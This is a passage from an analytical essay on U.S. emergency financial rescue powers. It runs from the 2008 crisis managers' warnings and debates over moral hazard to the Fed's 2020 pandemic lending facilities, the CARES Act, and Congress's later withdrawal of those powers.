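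The following year, in *Firefighting*, their book about the crisis, Bernanke, Geithner and Paulson (2019) called the belief that a law can prevent all future bailouts "a powerful but dangerous illusion". They accept that the reforms made a panic less likely, but they write that 2008 did so much damage partly because the government could not attack the panic with overwhelming force from the start. They fear that their successors will begin with even weaker tools. Raw Story's *Three officials who fought the financial crisis* (2019) quotes an extract that describes the emergency authorities as "in many ways even weaker than they were in 2007".

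Bernanke's signature is a little surprising because he had elsewhere accepted the loss of the power to lend to individual firms, on the ground that orderly liquidation had replaced such loans. The three men differed in how worried they were. Fortune (2018) reported that at a Brookings event that September, Geithner said Congress could restore the powers, but nobody could know how hard the politics would be "as you're slipping toward the abyss". Paulson would not say that "we couldn't do it today", according to RegReport (2018).

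Bloomberg's *Bernanke, Geithner, Paulson Voice Some Concern About Next Crisis* (July 2018) reported that the Fed's serving policymakers appeared confident they had the tools they needed. Their confidence is weak evidence against the warnings, because a central banker who announced a shortage of tools might frighten the markets.

Alvarez and colleagues, the agencies' chief lawyers in 2008, agree with their former bosses. They write that emergency tools a legislature adds during a crisis typically come too late, and that having them ready beforehand costs less. They argue that the government could still choose not to intervene in a particular crisis.

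Powers granted during a crisis typically arrive too late, but they can arrive in time if the trouble builds slowly and officials ask for them early. TARP's money, for example, arrived six weeks after Lehman failed. Congress also granted the powers over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac mid-crisis, in July 2008, but the Treasury already had them when the government took control of both companies that September.

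### Geithner's cycle

Geithner thinks that officials lose emergency powers because they use them. They react slowly at first, the crisis grows too large for the powers they hold, and the legislature grants more. They use the new powers to rescue firms that the public dislikes, and nobody can see the collapse they averted. Voters get angry, and politicians take the powers away and promise never to grant them again. Officials then enter the next crisis with too few powers.

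Timing makes the anger worse. A rescue usually comes well before the economy reaches bottom, so people keep losing their jobs while bank shares recover. The Treasury paid out its first capital in October 2008, and American unemployment peaked at 10 percent a year later. Someone laid off in the summer of 2009 could reasonably conclude that the rescue had worked only for the banks.

Officials who foresee this must either use a power and probably lose it, or hold back and be rightly blamed by the public for the damage.

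The cycle describes well what happened to the most unpopular powers of 2008, but the American record supports it less well as a general law. Congress let TARP lapse and narrowed the Fed's lending powers, as Geithner says. But Congress had barred the Treasury from repeating the money market guarantee before any TARP money went out, so anger at the results of the bank rescue cannot explain that ban. Congress also kept the higher limit on deposit insurance and created the orderly liquidation authority, and it had widened Section 13(3) after the stock market crash of 1987.

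### Asking legislators to decide beforehand

Geithner proposes that Congress decide before a crisis what officials may do and what goal they must pursue. He compares Congress to a town council, which makes sure that the fire department has enough trucks and hoses but does not vote on how to fight each fire. To limit officials' discretion, he suggests supermajority votes, separate approval by the central bank and the finance ministry, publication of the terms of each rescue, and a review afterwards.

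He thinks legislators are badly placed to decide during a panic. Members are safest opposing a rescue until their votes are essential, then supporting it and blaming someone else for the choices. Suppose 240 of the 435 House members want a rescue to pass, but 30 of them would rather let others take the blame. If all 30 vote no, the bill gets 210 votes and fails, although most members wanted it to pass. Nobody can show that this happened on 29 September 2008, when the bill got 205 votes.

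The comparison with a fire department leaves out the hardest part of a crisis manager's job, which is deciding who bears the losses. In 2008, officials decided that AIG's trading partners would get their money in full while Lehman's creditors would not. Geithner accepts that rescues raise questions of fairness, and he finds the argument from democratic accountability more compelling than the one from moral hazard.

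In a PBS interview he also drew a comparison with national security, where the country gives its leader emergency authority to protect it. American experience with that authority is not very reassuring, since presidents have renewed some national emergencies for decades with little review by Congress.

His plan also needs Congress to act when it has the least reason to. Geithner concedes in Chicago Booth's *Can We Handle the Next Financial Crisis?* that it is hard to gather the political will "in peacetime". A politician who votes for rescue powers in a calm year takes the blame at once, and any benefit will probably go to a successor.

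### Moral hazard and the people who are supposed to contain it

Critics of the powers worry that creditors who expect a rescue will lend to banks too cheaply. The American Action Forum calls such lending a rational response to government policy.

Geithner's main answer is regulation. He argues that if officials can force banks to hold more capital, they can offset much of the extra risk that a safety net encourages. He would also have the government charge rates well above normal for its help and set harsher terms for firms outside the regulated system.

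Marcus Stanley of Americans for Financial Reform, a group that campaigns for tighter rules, argues in The American Prospect that a large rescue power changes the incentives of regulators as well as bankers. Making banks hold more capital means a long fight with a rich industry, and regulators have less reason to start one if they know that public money will be available.

Geithner relies on regulators to contain moral hazard, while Stanley expects the rescue power to make them lax. Evidence from the years after 2008 cannot settle the dispute, because capital requirements rose and emergency powers shrank at the same time. Stanley could argue that regulators became stricter because they had less power to rescue firms, while Geithner could argue that the crisis would have made them stricter regardless of the limits on emergency lending.

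Geithner also wants to keep creditors unsure how quickly and how far the government would help, which should make them more careful in good years. But during a panic, that uncertainty gives them a reason to run, so officials would have to replace it with a firm promise almost overnight. They can do that only if they already hold the authority. John Taylor's proposal for published rules would instead let creditors know in advance what help to expect.

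Delay can create moral hazard as well. Geithner argues that creditors' losses at Lehman and Washington Mutual spread the run so widely that the government ended up guaranteeing far more than it otherwise would have. If so, refusing to protect the creditors of two firms led creditors of all the others to expect protection. The evidence from 2008 cannot prove that these losses spread the run, because other bad news arrived in the same weeks.

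Geithner argues that a standing guarantee might lead to fewer rescues of individual firms, because officials who could immediately protect the rest of the system would find it less dangerous to let one weak bank fail. Noema's *It's time to plan for the next financial crisis* similarly suggests that a guarantee authority could allow more market discipline. When officials let Lehman fail in September 2008, they had no such guarantee ready for other firms. The argument depends on officials using the power this way, but they would also be under pressure to save the weak bank.

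### Who consented, and when

Stanley objects to calling the FDIC's guarantee of bank debt a lost power. The FDIC can still guarantee bank debt if Congress passes a resolution, and he sees "a deeply anti-democratic bias" in treating the need for a vote of Congress as the end of the program. He is right about the law, but the crisis managers' best reply is that creditors may run before Congress votes.

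Cooper goes further in The Week and accuses the three men of wanting "quiet authoritarian power" for their successors. His best example is the Fed's currency swaps, which supplied foreign central banks with dollars in exchange for their own currencies. Citing the historian Adam Tooze's book *Crashed*, he reports that 14 central banks received swap lines, four of them with no size limit. The Fed turned down two other countries, which it has never named. A refusal could expose a country to a currency crisis, and voters had no say in the choice. But Congress left the swap power in place, so the restrictions on emergency lending don't address the case that troubles Cooper most.

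Both critics also complain about who got help. Stanley says the government used its emergency money for financial firms and left people who had lost jobs or homes to compete for funds in the ordinary budget. Cooper adds that the Treasury's main program for homeowners did not cut the amount that borrowers owed until 2012, although TARP had authorized such cuts. Bernanke and colleagues admit that the rescue did not keep millions of people from losing a job or a home, but reply that it protected the credit on which everyone else relied.

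This complaint is more about the terms of a rescue than its timing, since Congress could require help for households whether it grants standing authority or waits for a crisis. TARP suggests that a general instruction to help homeowners will not be enough if the same officials also have to save the banks.

A better reason to make officials ask Congress for emergency powers is that Congress can then set limits on them. Under the Treasury's first draft of TARP, quoted in Naked Capitalism's *Pigs Want To Feed at the Trough Again* (2018), the Secretary's decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". Because the Treasury needed a vote, Congress was able to remove that clause and allow limited court review.

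The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues in an article on emergency lawmaking that the pressures of an emergency can lead legislatures to delegate too little power as easily as too much. September 2008 offers an example of each. Officials asked for $700 billion to spend without court review, and nine days later the House refused to give them anything.

Consent given in advance can also be weak. Few people noticed when Congress opened Section 13(3) to securities firms in 1991. When the Fed used the clause for Bear Stearns in 2008, former Fed chairman Paul Volcker said it had gone to "the very edge of its lawful and implied powers". At a discussion of Philip Wallach's 2015 book on the crisis, the host at Brookings (2015) distinguished the legality of the government's actions from their legitimacy, which he thought harder to define. A standing power settles whether an action is legal, but it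 may do little for legitimacy if the public first learns of the power when officials use it.

### The witnesses' stake in the story

The crisis managers have reputations to defend. Sheila Bair, who chaired the FDIC during the crisis, recommended Geithner's memoir in her review but sensed that he was trying to justify his own decisions and prepare the public for future bailouts (Bair 2014).

According to Brookings (2018), the three men also led the project that documents the government's response. Brookings and the Yale School of Management commissioned the project's papers, including the one by Alvarez and colleagues, so the lawyers' agreement with their former bosses is not an independent opinion.

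A lack of legal power is also a convenient explanation for Lehman's failure. The economist Mankiw points to *The Fed and Lehman Brothers*, a book by his friend Laurence Ball, which argues that policymakers failed to do their jobs at a crucial moment. If Ball is right that the Fed could have saved Lehman, the worst failure of 2008 came from a decision, and a new statute would not have prevented it.

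Some earlier failures plainly had nothing to do with missing powers. The economist Lawrence Summers, who later advised President Obama, recalls that banks kept paying dividends through 2007 and 2008 and that nobody forced them to raise capital. In *Ten Years Later*, Summers (2019) wrote, "Nobody did much except react." Geithner himself expects governments to act late even when they have the tools, partly because they want to inflict some pain first. Restoring the powers would therefore remove only one cause of delay.

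Naked Capitalism, a blog hostile to the rescue, argues that men who misjudged the crisis should not design the response to the next one. It recalls that in 2007 Bernanke described the trouble in risky mortgages as contained. His error is a reason to limit officials' discretion, since those who missed one crisis may misjudge the next rescue. But it also supports granting a broad power, because if nobody can see a crisis coming, Congress cannot know in advance which narrow power to grant. CNN's *There's no way to avert the next financial crisis* (2018) quotes Geithner as saying that "there's no way to anticipate the full range of things" that can break a financial system.

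### Whether the limits bind

Stanley calls the changes to the Fed's authority "relatively minor". He says that by allowing broad lending programs, Congress ratified most of what the Fed had done. This is largely true of the Fed's support for whole markets, but much less true of guarantees.

CEPR (2018), the blog of a left-leaning research group in Washington, goes further and calls the claim that the Fed lacked authority to rescue Lehman absurd. It questions whether anyone would have stopped a rescue. The AIG lawsuit suggests that nobody would have done so in time.

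A law can restrain officials without a court order, because their own lawyers have to approve the loan. Geithner reported in 2016 that many people inside the Fed believed the new limits would deter and might prevent it from repeating some of its most valuable programs. He offers no names or memos, and he had left the government by then. Still, a cautious lawyer with a plausible objection can delay a loan by a day, which matters when a company has as little time as AIG did. The limits probably restrain officials most where the text is clearest, as in the ban on lending to a single company, and least where officials must judge solvency or purpose.

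### Why a ban on rescues may not hold

Marvin Goodfriend and Jeffrey Lacker, two economists at the Richmond Fed, described the underlying problem in a 1999 article, "Limited Commitment and Central Bank Lending". A central bank wants creditors to believe that it will not lend to insolvent firms, because they would then be more careful. But when a crisis comes, the careless loans have already been made. Refusing to help cannot undo them and will cause immediate damage, so the central bank helps. Creditors can foresee this years ahead, so they discount the central bank's promise not to lend.

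Goodfriend and Lacker compare limiting lending to controlling inflation. Central banks earned a reputation for keeping prices stable by accepting recessions when they had to, and they might earn one for limited lending by letting some institutions fail. But a recession to reduce inflation is painful but fairly controllable, while nobody knows how far a financial panic will spread once it starts.

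The legal scholar Adam Levitin, in "In Defense of Bailouts" (2011), doubts that a statute is a stronger commitment than a central banker's promise. He argues that deciding who bears the losses of a failing financial system is a political choice, so governments will abandon any rule set in advance if the public will not accept the result. The legislature that passed a ban can repeal it. Posner and Vermeule reach a related conclusion in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*. They find that after the attacks of September 2001 and in the crisis of 2008, broad political forces, not legal constraints, led Congress to delegate large new powers to the executive.

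If Levitin is right, a ban mostly adds delay. Geithner reaches the same conclusion, comparing a ban to locking the doors of the fire station. A ban is dangerous if it holds. But if creditors doubt that it will, they take the extra risk anyway, and officials still lack the tools when the crisis arrives.

A ban on rescues makes some creditors careful even if it can be repealed, because a legislature will usually repeal it only after a firm has failed. Lehman's creditors took heavy losses, and TARP began helping other firms no sooner than 18 days after Lehman failed. A creditor who fears that his bank will be the first to fail has a reason to check on it, even if he is sure that Congress will rescue later ones.

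The same problem came up in July 2026, when Kevin Warsh first testified to Congress as the Fed's chair. Representative Brad Sherman pointed out that the Fed had backed money market funds and asked whether it would do the same for issuers of stablecoins. Stablecoins are digital tokens whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, usually $1, much as money market funds do. In February, the Senate Banking Committee (2026) had published Senator Elizabeth Warren's demand that the Fed and the Treasury not prop up Bitcoin.

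Warsh said that the Fed did not want to be in the bailout business, but he twice declined to promise that it would not help in a run, according to *Warsh Twice Declines To Rule Out Fed Support* (2026). Williams (2026), in *Warsh doesn't want more bailouts, but won't commit to no bailouts*, also reported that he criticized past rescues without ruling out future ones. Bitcoin Magazine's *Fed Chair Warsh* presented the same exchange as a flat refusal to rescue the industry. The first two accounts are more convincing, because a central banker who does not want to rescue anyone may still do so.

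A flat refusal would not have bound the Fed. With the Treasury Secretary's approval, it could probably still open a lending program for stablecoin issuers as a class.

### What creditors seem to expect

The interest that creditors charge a bank partly reflects how likely they think a government rescue is. Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of becoming insolvent in a given year, and its creditors would then lose half their money unless the government stepped in. If they put the odds of a rescue at 70 percent, their expected loss is 2 percent × 50 percent × 30 percent, or 0.3 percent of the loan each year. If they put the odds at 30 percent, it is 0.7 percent, so they should charge more than twice the premium even though the bank is equally likely to become insolvent. A researcher who can estimate the risk of insolvency separately can therefore use the premium to infer the odds that creditors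 place on a rescue.

*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) gives an estimate of this kind for the largest American banks. The market-implied odds of a rescue fell significantly after the financial crisis. For a given risk of insolvency, the banks' cost of borrowing in wholesale markets rose by roughly 170 percent. That increase would turn a premium of 0.3 percentage points into about 0.8. According to the Australian National University, where two of the researchers work, the study covers six banks from 2001 to 2022, and the implied chance that the government would not rescue an insolvent one more than doubled.

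This is the best evidence against the view that creditors ignore reform. Many people had feared that the rescues of 2008 would lead investors to expect more, but the American Economic Association's *Still too big to fail?* (2025) stresses that the study suggests the opposite.

The study cannot show that the limits on emergency lending caused the change, because it compares big banks before and after the crisis, and much else changed in between. Lehman's failure showed creditors that they could lose money. Congress created orderly liquidation, which is designed to impose losses on a parent company's bondholders, and regulators later made the largest banks issue long-term debt to absorb such losses. The limits on Section 13(3) matter mostly for these groups' parent companies and securities arms, since their banks can still use the discount window. All of these changes push the estimate in the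 same direction.

Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2019), presenting an earlier version of the study, charted the cost of insuring the debt of five American and five European banks. They wrote in the heading that big-bank credit spreads had risen greatly since the crisis. The Dodd-Frank Act did not restrict the Bank of England or the European Central Bank, so the Act is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the rise. The comparison with Europe is loose, because Europe had its own debt crisis and rewrote its rules for failing banks.

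Prices also reflect how much investors dislike risk, so an implied probability is not a direct record of what anyone believes.

### A break-even example

These pieces fit together in a simple calculation. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured most of them.

Suppose that a severe crisis has a 4 percent chance of starting in any year, and that officials with a standing power would act fast enough to save the economy $500 billion. The power is then worth 4 percent of $500 billion, or $20 billion a year. Suppose also that the expectation of rescue leads firms to take risks that cost the economy $60 billion a year.

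A ban on rescues would not prevent all of that $60 billion in harm, because creditors would still expect Congress to relent. If q is the share of the harm that would continue under a ban, the ban prevents (1 − q) × $60 billion of harm a year but gives up the $20 billion benefit of acting quickly.

| q | Harm the ban prevents each year | Value of speed it gives up | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
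| 0.75 | $15 billion | $20 billion | Keep the power |
| 0.67 | $20 billion | $20 billion | No difference |
| 0.25 | $45 billion | $20 billion | Ban rescues |

With these numbers, the power is worth keeping if more than two-thirds of the harm would continue anyway. Someone who agrees with Levitin will put q close to 1 and want the power, while someone who thinks a ban would frighten creditors will put it much lower.

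The market evidence still leaves a wide range of possible values for q. Suppose that the harm is proportional to the chance of a rescue, and that the chance of no rescue doubled after the crisis. If it rose from 10 to 20 percent, the chance of a rescue fell from 90 to 80 percent, and q is 80/90, or about 0.89. If it rose from 40 to 80 percent, the chance of a rescue fell from 60 to 20 percent, and q is about 0.33. The same doubling supports keeping the power in the first case and banning rescues in the second. Both figures also depend on the assumption that the legal limits caused the whole change. If the limits caused only half of the fall in the second case, they lowered the chance of a rescue from 60 to 40 percent, and q is about 0.67, which is the break-even point.

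The other numbers matter as much as q. If tough capital rules cut the harm from $60 billion to $30 billion, the power is worth keeping whenever q is above one-third. This is Geithner's case for combining strong regulation with strong emergency powers. If Stanley is right that a standing power makes regulators lax, the harm might grow to $100 billion, and q would have to exceed 0.8.

A legislature could also try to make crises rarer. *The Catastrophic Failure of 2008 Shows Where Kevin Warsh Should Start*, an opinion article on InsuranceNewsNet, argues that reformers should have concentrated on funding that investors can suddenly withdraw. Technology companies own riskier things than banks do, such as rockets and data centers, but they are financed by shareholders, who cannot demand their money back. If a shift toward shareholder funding cut the yearly chance of a severe crisis from 4 percent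 to 1 percent, the standing power would be worth only $5 billion a year.

Kathryn Judge discusses such proposals in *Guarantor of Last Resort*, including some that would bar banks that take deposits from making loans. She notes that policymakers have repeatedly rejected them as too costly and infeasible, and she doubts that they would work unless they also kept financial firms from inventing new ways to borrow short-term.

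## Granting and withdrawing powers within one year: 2020

The Covid-19 pandemic set off the first market-wide panic since Congress narrowed the government's emergency powers in 2010. In March 2020 investors sold almost every kind of bond to raise cash. The Senate Banking Committee's *The Quarterly CARES Act Report to Congress* (2021), the record of a December 2020 hearing, quotes earlier testimony by Kent Hiteshew, a Fed official. He said that investors pulled more than $41 billion out of the municipal bond market in under three weeks, and that state and local governments effectively could not borrow.

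### Six facilities in ten days

President Trump declared a national emergency on 13 March. The table shows the number of days from then until the Fed announced each lending program. The dates come from *Unlucky*, a guide by the law firm White & Case to the legislation that followed.

| Announced | Days | What the Fed would finance | Based on a 2008 program? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March | 4 | Commercial paper | Yes |
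| 17 March | 4 | Primary dealers | Yes |
| 18 March | 5 | Purchases of money market funds' assets | Yes, with wider collateral |
| 23 March | 10 | Securities backed by consumer and business loans | Yes |
| 23 March | 10 | Corporate bonds (two facilities, for new and existing bonds) | No |
| 6 April | 24 | Banks' government-backed loans to small businesses | No |
| 9 April | 27 | State and city debt | No |
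| 9 April | 27 | Bank loans to midsize businesses (the Main Street program) | No |

The Fed moved fastest where it could copy a 2008 design. Every program served a whole class of borrowers, as the Dodd-Frank Act required, and Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin approved each one. The Fed bought corporate bonds by lending to a company it controlled, as it had done for commercial paper in 2008.

Before Congress had approved any money for these programs, Mnuchin pledged $50 billion from the Exchange Stabilization Fund. According to the Congressional Research Service, he pledged $10 billion to each of the six March facilities except the one for primary dealers, whose loans had to be fully covered by collateral.

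Congress banned the use of this fund to guarantee money market funds in 2008, but Mnuchin could still support the same market by using the fund to cover the Fed's losses.

### What Congress added

Trump signed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief law, on 27 March, two weeks after declaring the emergency. It gave the Treasury $500 billion for loans and investments, with up to $46 billion for direct loans to airlines and businesses critical to national security, and at least $454 billion to support Fed lending (Scott, Labonte and colleagues, 2021, *Treasury and Federal Reserve Financial Assistance in Title IV*). The Fed's programs still had to meet the requirements of Section 13(3), including those on collateral and solvency.

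Congress also temporarily restored two guarantee powers it had restricted after 2008. It gave the FDIC advance approval to guarantee bank debt until the end of the year, so officials would not have to wait for a joint resolution. It also suspended the ban on using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to guarantee money market funds, as Weaver's *Temporary CARES Act Relief and Financial Institutions* explains.

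Neither the FDIC nor the Treasury opened a guarantee program under these provisions. The Fed had announced its facility for money market funds nine days before the act passed, and banks faced no general run on their debt. Officials' new power to offer a guarantee overnight may still have reassured creditors, but that benefit is hard to measure.

The Treasury did make direct loans, but slowly. It approved 35, worth almost $22 billion, and made the first in July and the rest between late September and mid-November. Scott and colleagues suggest that the Fed might not have been able to make these loans legally, because its programs must be broad-based and cannot be set up to save companies from bankruptcy. This is the clearest case of the 2010 limits affecting the 2020 response. Congress gave the Treasury the power to lend within two weeks, but the Treasury took more than three months to make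 its first loan.

### How a small Treasury stake supports a large program

The Treasury used the new money to invest in the companies through which the Fed lent, and its stake absorbed the first losses. The Fed could then lend several times the value of the stake and still argue that it had protected itself, as long as nobody expected losses to exceed the stake.

The municipal facility had a $35 billion Treasury stake and a lending limit of $500 billion. If it had lent the full amount and lost 4 percent, the Treasury would have borne the entire $20 billion loss. A 7 percent loss would have used up the Treasury's stake. At 10 percent, the facility would have lost $50 billion, and the Fed would have had to cover the last $15 billion.

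The table gives the figures for all the programs that the CARES Act supported, from Scott and colleagues.

| Program | Treasury stake | Lending limit | Limit as a multiple of the stake | Outstanding, end of 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate bonds | $75 billion | $750 billion | 10 | $14.1 billion |
| Securities backed by loans | $10 billion | $100 billion | 10 | $4.1 billion |
| Main Street | $75 billion | $600 billion | 8 | $16.5 billion |
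| Municipal debt | $35 billion | $500 billion | 14 | $6.4 billion |
| Total | $195 billion | $1,950 billion | 10 | $41.1 billion |

The Treasury's stake protects the Fed's accounts but not taxpayers, who ultimately bear the losses of both institutions. The stake mainly helps the Fed meet a legal requirement. Section 13(3) requires enough security to protect taxpayers from losses, and a restaurant chain or a small city may have no bonds to pledge. With the Treasury's money available to absorb losses, the Fed could lend to such borrowers on weaker collateral than it would otherwise accept.

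The programs lent about 2 percent of their combined limit. Even if borrowers had repaid nothing, the Treasury's stake would have covered the losses more than four times over. Scott and colleagues attribute the low demand to the markets' recovery soon after the Fed announced the programs and to the better terms that private lenders then offered.

### What the announcements did

The Fed concluded that it had calmed the bond markets largely by promising to lend. It wrote in its Financial Stability Report that corporate and municipal bond markets improved rapidly "well ahead of the facilities' actual opening", a passage that Senator Mike Crapo, the Republican chairman, read at the Senate Banking Committee hearing. After the announcements, companies outside finance issued more than $1 trillion of new bonds, and states and cities issued more than $250 billion. Private investors bought almost all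 of this debt.

The facility for new corporate bonds had bought nothing by 30 November. The facility for existing bonds began buying in May, about seven weeks after the Fed announced it. At the end of the year, the two together held less than 2 percent of their combined $750 billion limit.

Boeing shows how a company could benefit without borrowing from the government. Congress reportedly had Boeing in mind when it set aside $17 billion for businesses critical to national security. On 30 April, before any of the programs backed by the CARES Act was fully operating, Boeing sold $25 billion of bonds to private investors and ruled out federal aid, so it avoided the act's limits on executive pay, dividends and share buybacks. Investors may have been willing to lend partly because the Fed had promised to support the bond market, but Boeing paid the government nothing for that promise. The Treasury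 lent only part of the $17 billion, most of it to YRC, a trucking company that gave the government almost 30 percent of its shares in return.

The Fed's evidence compares markets before and after the announcements, so it can't isolate their effect. On 23 March, the day it announced the corporate bond facilities, the Fed also promised to buy as many Treasury securities as necessary. Investors also knew that the Senate, which passed the CARES Act two days later, was negotiating a large sum for Fed lending. Part of the recovery may therefore have come from investors expecting Congress to grant that money.

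The facility for existing bonds could buy only bonds that matured in five years or less, so a researcher can compare a company's four-year bonds with its six-year bonds. If the four-year bonds gained more after the announcement, the likely reason is the promise to buy them, since news about the company would affect both. This method would probably understate the benefit, because a company that can refinance its short-term debt is also less likely to default on its long-term debt.

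The announcements probably mattered a great deal, because the bond markets revived before the Fed had bought any corporate bonds and while the pandemic was still getting worse. A promise can have this effect only if investors believe the central bank has both the legal authority and the money to keep it.

### Mnuchin ends the programs

On 17 November Powell, the Fed's chairman, said publicly of ending the emergency programs, "I don't think that time is yet," according to PBS's *Mnuchin rejects renewal of some Federal Reserve emergency loan programs*. Two days later Mnuchin told him to end the programs that used CARES Act money by the close of the year and return the unused money. The U.S. Treasury's *Letter from Secretary Steven T. Mnuchin on the Status of Facilities* (2020) put the amount Congress could reuse at $455 billion, including $429 billion that had been meant for Fed lending. Mnuchin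 extended four other programs by 90 days, including those for commercial paper and money market funds.

The Fed objected publicly but agreed the next day to return the money. Powell pointed out in his reply, *Letter from Chair Powell to Secretary Mnuchin regarding emergency lending facilities* (2020), that the Exchange Stabilization Fund still had money of its own to support new lending. Banking Dive put the fund at $74 billion. At ten dollars of lending for each dollar of Treasury money, that could have supported about $740 billion in loans.

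Mnuchin told the senators that his choice was "not an economic decision". Under the CARES Act, the authority to make new loans and investments would end on 31 December, and he had helped negotiate that clause. He argued that if the deadline did not apply to the Fed's programs, he could have committed the whole $500 billion at the start and kept lending it forever.

Brookings' *What's next for the Treasury-Fed COVID-19 lending facilities* (2020) rejects his reading. The deadline applied to the Treasury's authority under the CARES Act, whereas the Fed's authority to lend came from the Federal Reserve Act. After 31 December the Treasury could not invest more in the programs, but the Fed could keep lending against what the Treasury had already invested. Scott and colleagues also conclude that the Fed's programs did not have to close when the Treasury's authority ended.

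The critics have the better reading of the text. But extending a Fed program requires the Treasury Secretary's approval, so Mnuchin could have ended the programs because he thought markets no longer needed them. By claiming that the law left him no choice, he avoided defending that judgment while infections were rising.

### Congress makes the decision harder to reverse

Joe Biden had won the presidential election that November, and his Treasury Secretary could have tried to restart the programs. Congress prevented this in a spending and relief law that Trump signed on 27 December, nine months after the CARES Act. The new law canceled the $429 billion and barred the Fed from lending any more through the programs the CARES Act had supported, apart from a few Main Street loans already in progress. It also barred the Treasury from using the Exchange Stabilization Fund to support any program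 that was "the same" as one of them. The program for securities backed by loans was exempt, possibly because it dated from 2008. The U.S. Treasury's *Notes to the Financial Statements* record that the department lost a further $49.8 billion of its CARES Act money in January.

In *Coronavirus*, a speech to the Senate on 20 December, the Republican senator Pat Toomey (2020) explained why his party wanted the restrictions. He said the programs had succeeded in getting private credit flowing, and he feared that Democrats would use them for other purposes. A bill passed by the House would have made the Fed lend to states for ten years at 0.25 percent interest, even if they could borrow elsewhere. He argued that Congress should decide openly whether to subsidize states or struggling industries, because a central bank with that job would face constant pressure from politicians.

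Democrats replied that many borrowers still needed help. A letter published by Senator Van Hollen's office said the closing date was too early for the Main Street and municipal programs to be fully effective. Sherrod Brown, the senior Democrat on the Banking Committee, noted that the government had not cut the minimum Main Street loan to $100,000 until the end of October. He accused Mnuchin of trying to sabotage the economy on his way out of office. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, also objected to the closures.

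Toomey had a reasonable case for ending the programs, since they were lending little and companies were borrowing at a record pace. He also had a concrete example of the use he feared. His case for a permanent bar is weaker. At the hearing he pointed out that Mnuchin's announcement had not disturbed the markets, but investors then had reason to think that officials could reopen the programs if trouble returned. Their calm is weak evidence of how they would react in a new panic if officials had to ask Congress first.

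Canceling most of the authority saved almost nothing, as Scott and colleagues explain, so the hope of freeing money for other purposes was mistaken. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that the $500 billion would add only $1 billion to the deficit, because it expected borrowers to repay the loans. Spending $429 billion on grants would have added about that much to the deficit.

This withdrawal fits only part of Geithner's theory that officials lose emergency powers because the public resents the firms they rescue. Congress did take back powers after officials used them successfully. But Toomey praised the rescue and objected to what the next administration might do with the powers.

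### How much the bar restricts

Toomey told the Senate that he had secured a ban on a "clone or a near clone" of the closed programs, but the law bans only programs that are "the same". White & Case conclude that the ban hardly restricts the Fed, because officials could change a program's design and open it again. They could also finance it with Treasury money from another source. Another clause preserves the rest of the Fed's authority under Section 13(3) as it stood before the CARES Act.

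The Fed could also lend without the Treasury's money by applying larger haircuts to collateral, so that the borrower's own assets absorb the first losses. That would work for a large company with good bonds but not for a business with little to pledge. For cities, the Fed has a separate power to buy municipal debt that matures within six months.

White & Case are probably right about the text, but their alternatives would take time. Lawyers would have to decide how different a new program must be, and a Treasury Secretary might refuse to approve one that Congress had apparently meant to forbid. In March 2020 the Fed faced no such dispute and announced support for corporate bonds ten days after the emergency declaration.

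### Did the limits of 2010 do any harm?

One reading of 2020 is that the limits were harmless because Congress acted quickly. It restored the missing guarantees two weeks after the emergency declaration, and officials never needed them. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, similarly said in the December debate that Congress would be ready to act in a future crisis, as it had been in 2008 and 2020.

The order of events only partly supports Cotton's argument. The Fed had announced six facilities before the CARES Act became law, so much of the credit belongs to the standing authority Congress had left in place in 2010. His other example, the 2008 rescue, is also weak, because the House rejected the rescue before accepting it, and the delay probably made the panic worse.

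The other reading is that consent was unusually easy to get in 2020. The Senate passed the CARES Act by 96 votes to 0, whereas 25 senators had voted against TARP. Nobody blamed banks for the virus, and the same law sent money to households and small businesses. The House Financial Services Committee Republicans' summary of the draft bill, *Key Financial Services Provisions in the CARES Act Text Released Sunday* (2020), listed the lifting of the money market restriction among the bill's benefits. Less than three years earlier, House Republicans had voted to narrow the Fed's emergency lending further.

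The second reading is more convincing as a guide to future banking crises. Legislators who supported the CARES Act were helping employers that the government had ordered to close, which is much easier to explain to voters than guaranteeing the debts of reckless banks. The panic of 2020 also hit whole markets at once, a problem that broad-based lending can address. No firm like AIG came to the Fed close to failure, so the episode did not show how much harm the ban on lending to a single company could do.

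Congress showed in 2020 that it can grant emergency powers quickly when the cause is plain and the help is widely shared, but putting those powers into practice took longer. The programs that relied on CARES Act money were not fully operating until some time between 12 May and 4 September, by which point the economy was often already recovering.

### Enforcing the limits in court

Both readings assume that the Fed obeyed the law. In *Sue the Fed*, the legal scholar Verret argues that some of its 2020 programs broke the restrictions Congress had imposed ten years earlier, and that nobody could do anything about it.

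One of Verret's examples is the interest rate on loans to primary dealers. The Fed's rule calls for a penalty rate, but in March 2020 it charged dealers the same rate as banks at the discount window, which was the top of its target range for overnight rates. Verret does not consider that a penalty. The Fed could reply that dealers normally borrow overnight at rates within the target range, so a rate at the top is still slightly expensive. Verret's objection seems stronger, because such a small premium would give a dealer little reason to look elsewhere first.

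He also doubts that the Fed can judge its new borrowers. The Fed examines many banks regularly and knows a good deal about their loans, but it has no such knowledge of a manufacturer or a city. He argues that Bagehot's conditions therefore matter more when the Fed lends outside banking, but that officials have little incentive to respect them because they will not bear the later consequences of moral hazard.

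Verret wants Congress to give private parties the right to sue when the Fed breaks the limits on lending to non-banks. He has a stake in the question, since he oversaw the Fed's 2015 rule as a lawyer for the House Financial Services Committee and drafted some of the further restrictions that the House passed in 2017. But he praises the rule's definition of insolvency because it goes further than the statute required.

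The slow and inconclusive AIG lawsuit supports his complaint that existing remedies are weak. The Brookings commentary unintentionally supports it too, by suggesting that the Fed could make riskier loans without the Treasury's money and count on gains elsewhere on its balance sheet to protect taxpayers. If such gains can satisfy the requirement to protect taxpayers, the requirement will rarely stop a loan the Fed wants to make.

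A right to sue could be dangerous if judges could halt a program during a panic. The corporate bond facilities seem to have worked mainly because investors trusted the Fed's announcement. A lawsuit filed the next day would have given them a reason to doubt it, even if the Fed eventually won. Congress could avoid much of this danger by letting courts rule on a program's legality only after it closes, with no power to undo its loans. Borrowers could then still rely on the money, and the Fed's lawyers would know that a judge would eventually review their reasoning.

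## Using the narrowed powers at speed: the bank runs of March 2023

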